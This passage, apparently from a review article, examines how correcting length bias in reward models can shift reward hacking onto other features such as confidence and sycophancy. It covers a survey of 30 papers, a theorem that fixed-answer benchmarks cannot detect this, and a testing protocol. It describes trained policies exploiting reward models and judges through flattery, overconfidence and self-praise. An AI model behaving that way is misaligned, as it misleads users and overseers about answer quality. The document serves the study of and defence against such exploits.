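The edit combined corrections for up to four features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing length. Sycophancy was one of the candidate features, and the drop in sycophancy may therefore have been intended. Correcting several features at once may be a good way to avoid substitution. Liu and colleagues also asked the judge about unsupported confidence, the most relevant measure for comparison with the GRPO length-penalty experiment, but they don't report the result.

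Liu and colleagues also used best-of-N selection to test a version of the reward model that corrects only one feature. With 256 candidates from the Llama policy, this version selected answers averaging 232 words, compared with 267 for the original reward model. The share judged unnecessarily verbose fell from 74% to 66%, and average quality rose from 4.43 to 4.56 out of 10. This is a partial check because selection can only choose among answers the policy already writes, which gives a new exploit less chance to develop than training does.

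Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor and also saw no loss of quality. Their chat policy's answers grew longer while performance improved, then shortened once performance leveled off. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer. This suggests that the policy first learned what to add and later removed what it didn't need. But high benchmark scores and short answers don't rule out a shift toward confident or flattering answers, especially if the benchmark's judge also scores those higher.

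### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning to find out whether published corrections had caused substitution. They checked whether each paper measured the change in quality after policy training or best-of-N selection, and whether it tracked features the correction didn't target.

| Evidence about the resulting answers | Papers |
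|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but the paper did not track enough other features to rule out substitution | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

The five papers in the first group don't establish substitution, because a fall in quality could also come from overcorrection. For two of them, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests. In a third, Park and colleagues' paper on length-regularized DPO, the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% in one setting on Reddit summaries. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With 256 comparisons per policy, an 11-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' estimate for that setting. However, each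 policy came from a single training run.

The twelve papers that reported improved quality include those on ODIN, FiMi-RM and response-conditioned training. Three of the twelve also tracked answer length, and one of these counted refusals. But length was often what the correction was meant to change, so measuring it again doesn't show whether substitution occurred. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence of the resulting policies.

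This lack of evidence doesn't mean that the methods failed. Human raters preferred ODIN's policies at matched length, for example, so any new exploit must have gone unnoticed or been outweighed by other improvements. The survey's standard is also demanding, since a paper must specify which features count as superficial and show that none of them changed. Even a paper that met this standard could rule out substitution only among the features it listed.

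## Why reward-model benchmarks cannot show that the exploit is gone

Developers often test a length correction on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which consists of prompts with answers collected in advance. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes new answers, which may be quite unlike those in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can establish whether a correction removed an exploit, moved it to another feature, or made the policy worse.

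### From benchmark accuracy to a trained policy

Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to produce better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise, using other reward models as the measure of true quality. Lamparth and colleagues report a rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

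*R-Align* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two reward models that write out a judgment before choosing an answer had comparable scores on three benchmarks. Researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of science, coding and other skills, one policy kept improving while the other's scores collapsed.

Length can cause the same kind of divergence. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The paper finds that a reward model's vulnerability to such exploits mattered more than its RewardBench score for how well it worked in training.

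*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to a likely reason why benchmarks cannot show that the exploit is gone. During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other answers can be misleading. The problem is worse when a developer tests a correction on the data used to fit it. If the developer estimates the reward's dependence on length and subtracts it, the remaining dependence on length in those data is zero by construction.

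### Defining the outcomes

Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same reference policy, $\pi$ on the original reward and $\pi'$ on the corrected one. Let $r^*$ be the true quality of an answer and $\phi_j$ a feature that the correction doesn't target, such as confidence. The outcome depends on two kinds of change:

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

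| True quality | No untargeted feature changes | An untargeted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A feature counts only if changing it alone would leave quality the same. If answers become more complete, for example, that isn't substitution.

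Lamparth and colleagues count a change in an untargeted feature as bias substitution whichever direction it goes. Their definition would include a correction that reduced flattery and left quality the same, which stretches the term. A better definition would require the policy to exploit the untargeted feature more than before, and the examples below meet that stricter condition.

### A worked example with length and confidence

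Suppose the length and confidence of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward is the length plus half the confidence, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. With a normal distribution and a linear reward, completing the square shows that the result is another normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Only the means shift, by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $w$ contains the reward weights:

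$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Average length rises by 0.75 standard deviations, but average confidence doesn't change. Rewarding confidence raises it by 0.5, but rewarding length lowers it by the same amount because longer answers are less confident.

Now the developer removes the length weight:

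$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Average confidence is now half a standard deviation higher, but the correction left its weight at 0.5, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal the increase.

Average length also ends up below the reference policy's, even though the corrected reward gives length no weight. This happens because the policy shifts toward confident answers, which tend to be short. So a drop in length below the reference policy's doesn't necessarily mean the correction was too strong.

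In general, removing a length weight of $a$ changes the average of feature $j$ by $-a\,\Sigma_{j,\text{len}}/\beta$. This change depends on how the feature varies with length in the reference policy's answers, which a benchmark of other answers doesn't measure.

### The impossibility theorem

To bring in true quality, add a third feature, correctness, with a variance of 1 and a reward weight of 1. Suppose that true quality is simply correctness, and that correctness and confidence are uncorrelated. The reward model, the correction and $\beta$ stay the same, but the developer can start from four different reference policies:

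| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark's answers and their scores are the same in all four cases, so its result must be the same too. Lamparth and colleagues use this idea to prove a theorem that covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any other metric that depends only on a fixed set of answers. The theorem holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer and has measured all the relevant features.

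The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so that feature falls under the proof's substitution case, which wouldn't count under the stricter definition. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, fixes this without affecting the rest of the argument.

The theorem still applies when a benchmark includes more kinds of answers. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories, covering exploits such as fake authority, flattery and polished writing that hides errors. The benchmark can show that a reward model favors answers that use one of these exploits, but not how often a particular policy will use it after a correction.

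The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, not that they are common, so it doesn't imply that benchmarks are useless. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reasonably calls benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for good training but not a guarantee of it. The paper finds its benchmark a good guide for best-of-N selection, but recommends that developers who use PPO adapt the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model to their own setup instead of just downloading the model.

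If the benchmark's answers come from the reference policy, an evaluator who knows $\beta$ can also get around the theorem by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works badly when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example with length and confidence, lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would make the weights for the original reward so uneven that a million answers would be only about as informative as six equally weighted ones.

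### Why rescaling changes the policy but no ranking

Doubling every reward leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. In the example, the corrected reward would then raise confidence by 1 standard deviation instead of 0.5.

Corrections usually change the scale of the rewards too. In the two-feature example, removing the length weight lowers the rewards' standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.50, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. If the developer multiplied the corrected rewards by 1.73 to restore the original spread, confidence would rise by 0.87 instead of 0.50. Two developers could therefore apply the same correction and report the same ranking accuracy, but get side effects of different sizes.

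A correction can also increase the spread of the reward. If the length weight had been 0.25, the two terms of the reward would have partly canceled, and removing length would have raised the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.50.

### Where current benchmarks fall

RewardBench and the main accuracy score of RewardBench 2 use fixed answers, so the theorem applies to both. RewardBench 2 also has a ties category whose scoring depends on the size of the reward. This helps with rescaling but not with the difference between benchmark answers and policy answers.

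RM-Bench also uses fixed answers, but it better exposes a preference for style. Its top-ranked reward model averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on the Easy split, 74.7% on a split with matched styles and 46.6% on the Hard split. The RM-Bench paper also compares benchmark scores with PPO results for four reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks. These comparisons can show which benchmark better predicts policy quality, but they don't measure how a new correction changes a policy.

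Length-controlled AlpacaEval falls outside the theorem because it judges answers that the policy wrote. But it only estimates the change in quality and doesn't measure confidence or sycophancy. A higher win rate could therefore mean successful mitigation, contaminated success or, if the judge shares the reward model's biases, even harmful substitution.

### A protocol for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the outcome can be identified from average quality and the average of each listed feature, measured on answers from the policies before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use only those averages, but it is useful because it applies however the developer made the correction. For example, length-balanced data and modified DPO losses produce a new policy to measure, even though they produce no corrected score to inspect.

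Their recommendations, with a few additions, lead to the following test:

1. **List the features to track before training.** The list should include length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and refusals.
2. **Train matched policies.** Use the original and corrected rewards with the same reference policy, prompts and KL coefficient, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction. A further run with the corrected rewards rescaled to their original spread shows how much of the effect comes from scale.
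3. **Compare answers to new prompts.** Measure every listed feature, and measure quality with something other than the reward model or the judge used in training.
4. **Vary the strength of the correction.** If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions.
5. **Change the starting point.** Repeat the test with a reference policy from another model family, and fit the correction to another source of data.

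Best-of-N selection is a cheaper but only partial first check.

An automated search can help build the list of features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the Skywork reward model they used in their GRPO experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored ten that a judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation attributed to an official.

Measured changes are never exactly zero, so the developer has to allow for noise. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as real if it exceeds the margin of error. With five independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to change when none did. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions. The opposite mistake is to treat a wide confidence interval around zero as proof that nothing changed. To avoid this,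 a developer can decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable and require the whole interval to fall within that limit.

Trying weaker versions of the correction shows whether the full correction was too strong. If none of them beats the original reward, the correction probably removed something associated with quality. In the overcorrection case in the table, removing half of the length weight lowers correctness by 0.25 instead of 0.5, so no partial correction improves on the original policy. This happens because the reference policy's longer answers were more often correct, even though length itself added nothing to quality.

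The data used to fit the correction can matter just as much. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the reward curves upward with length, and they vary only the average length of the answers used for fitting. On unusually short answers, the fitted length weight is −1.4, so subtracting the length term rewards length, and true quality rises by 0.14. On answers of ordinary length, the fitted weight is 1, and subtracting the term lowers true quality by 0.10.

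Some researchers already use parts of this protocol. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training against checklists, grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks how far the training judge overrates the policy, and checks the training reward to make sure a correction isn't merely slowing learning. It doesn't track a separate list of features such as confidence, so it could detect a loss of quality without identifying the new exploit.

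### What the protocol can miss

The test covers only the listed features, so a policy could still exploit another one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by having a large language model look for new exploits while the policy trains. The list then depends less on what the developer thought of beforehand, though the language model can also miss exploits.

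Averages can also hide a harmful change. Suppose a policy is right half the time and always states a confidence of 80%. After a correction, it states 70% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is still 80%, but higher confidence now means the answer is wrong. The AUROC measure from the GRPO experiment could detect this change. Similarly, an average length of 200 tokens could come from a mixture of answers that are far too short and far too long.

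The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of true quality. The sufficiency theorem assumes that the evaluator has one, but in practice the evaluator will use a benchmark, a judge or a group of people. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against judges with planted biases, such as favoring self-praise. Some of the policies that learned to exploit these biases got worse at the kind of task they were trained for, but their Arena-Hard scores barely fell. A general benchmark can therefore miss damage that a test closer to the training task would catch.

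Human experts may not be able to establish that the exploit is gone either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches, not carelessness. One psychiatrist could therefore judge a correction successful while another considered it an overcorrection.
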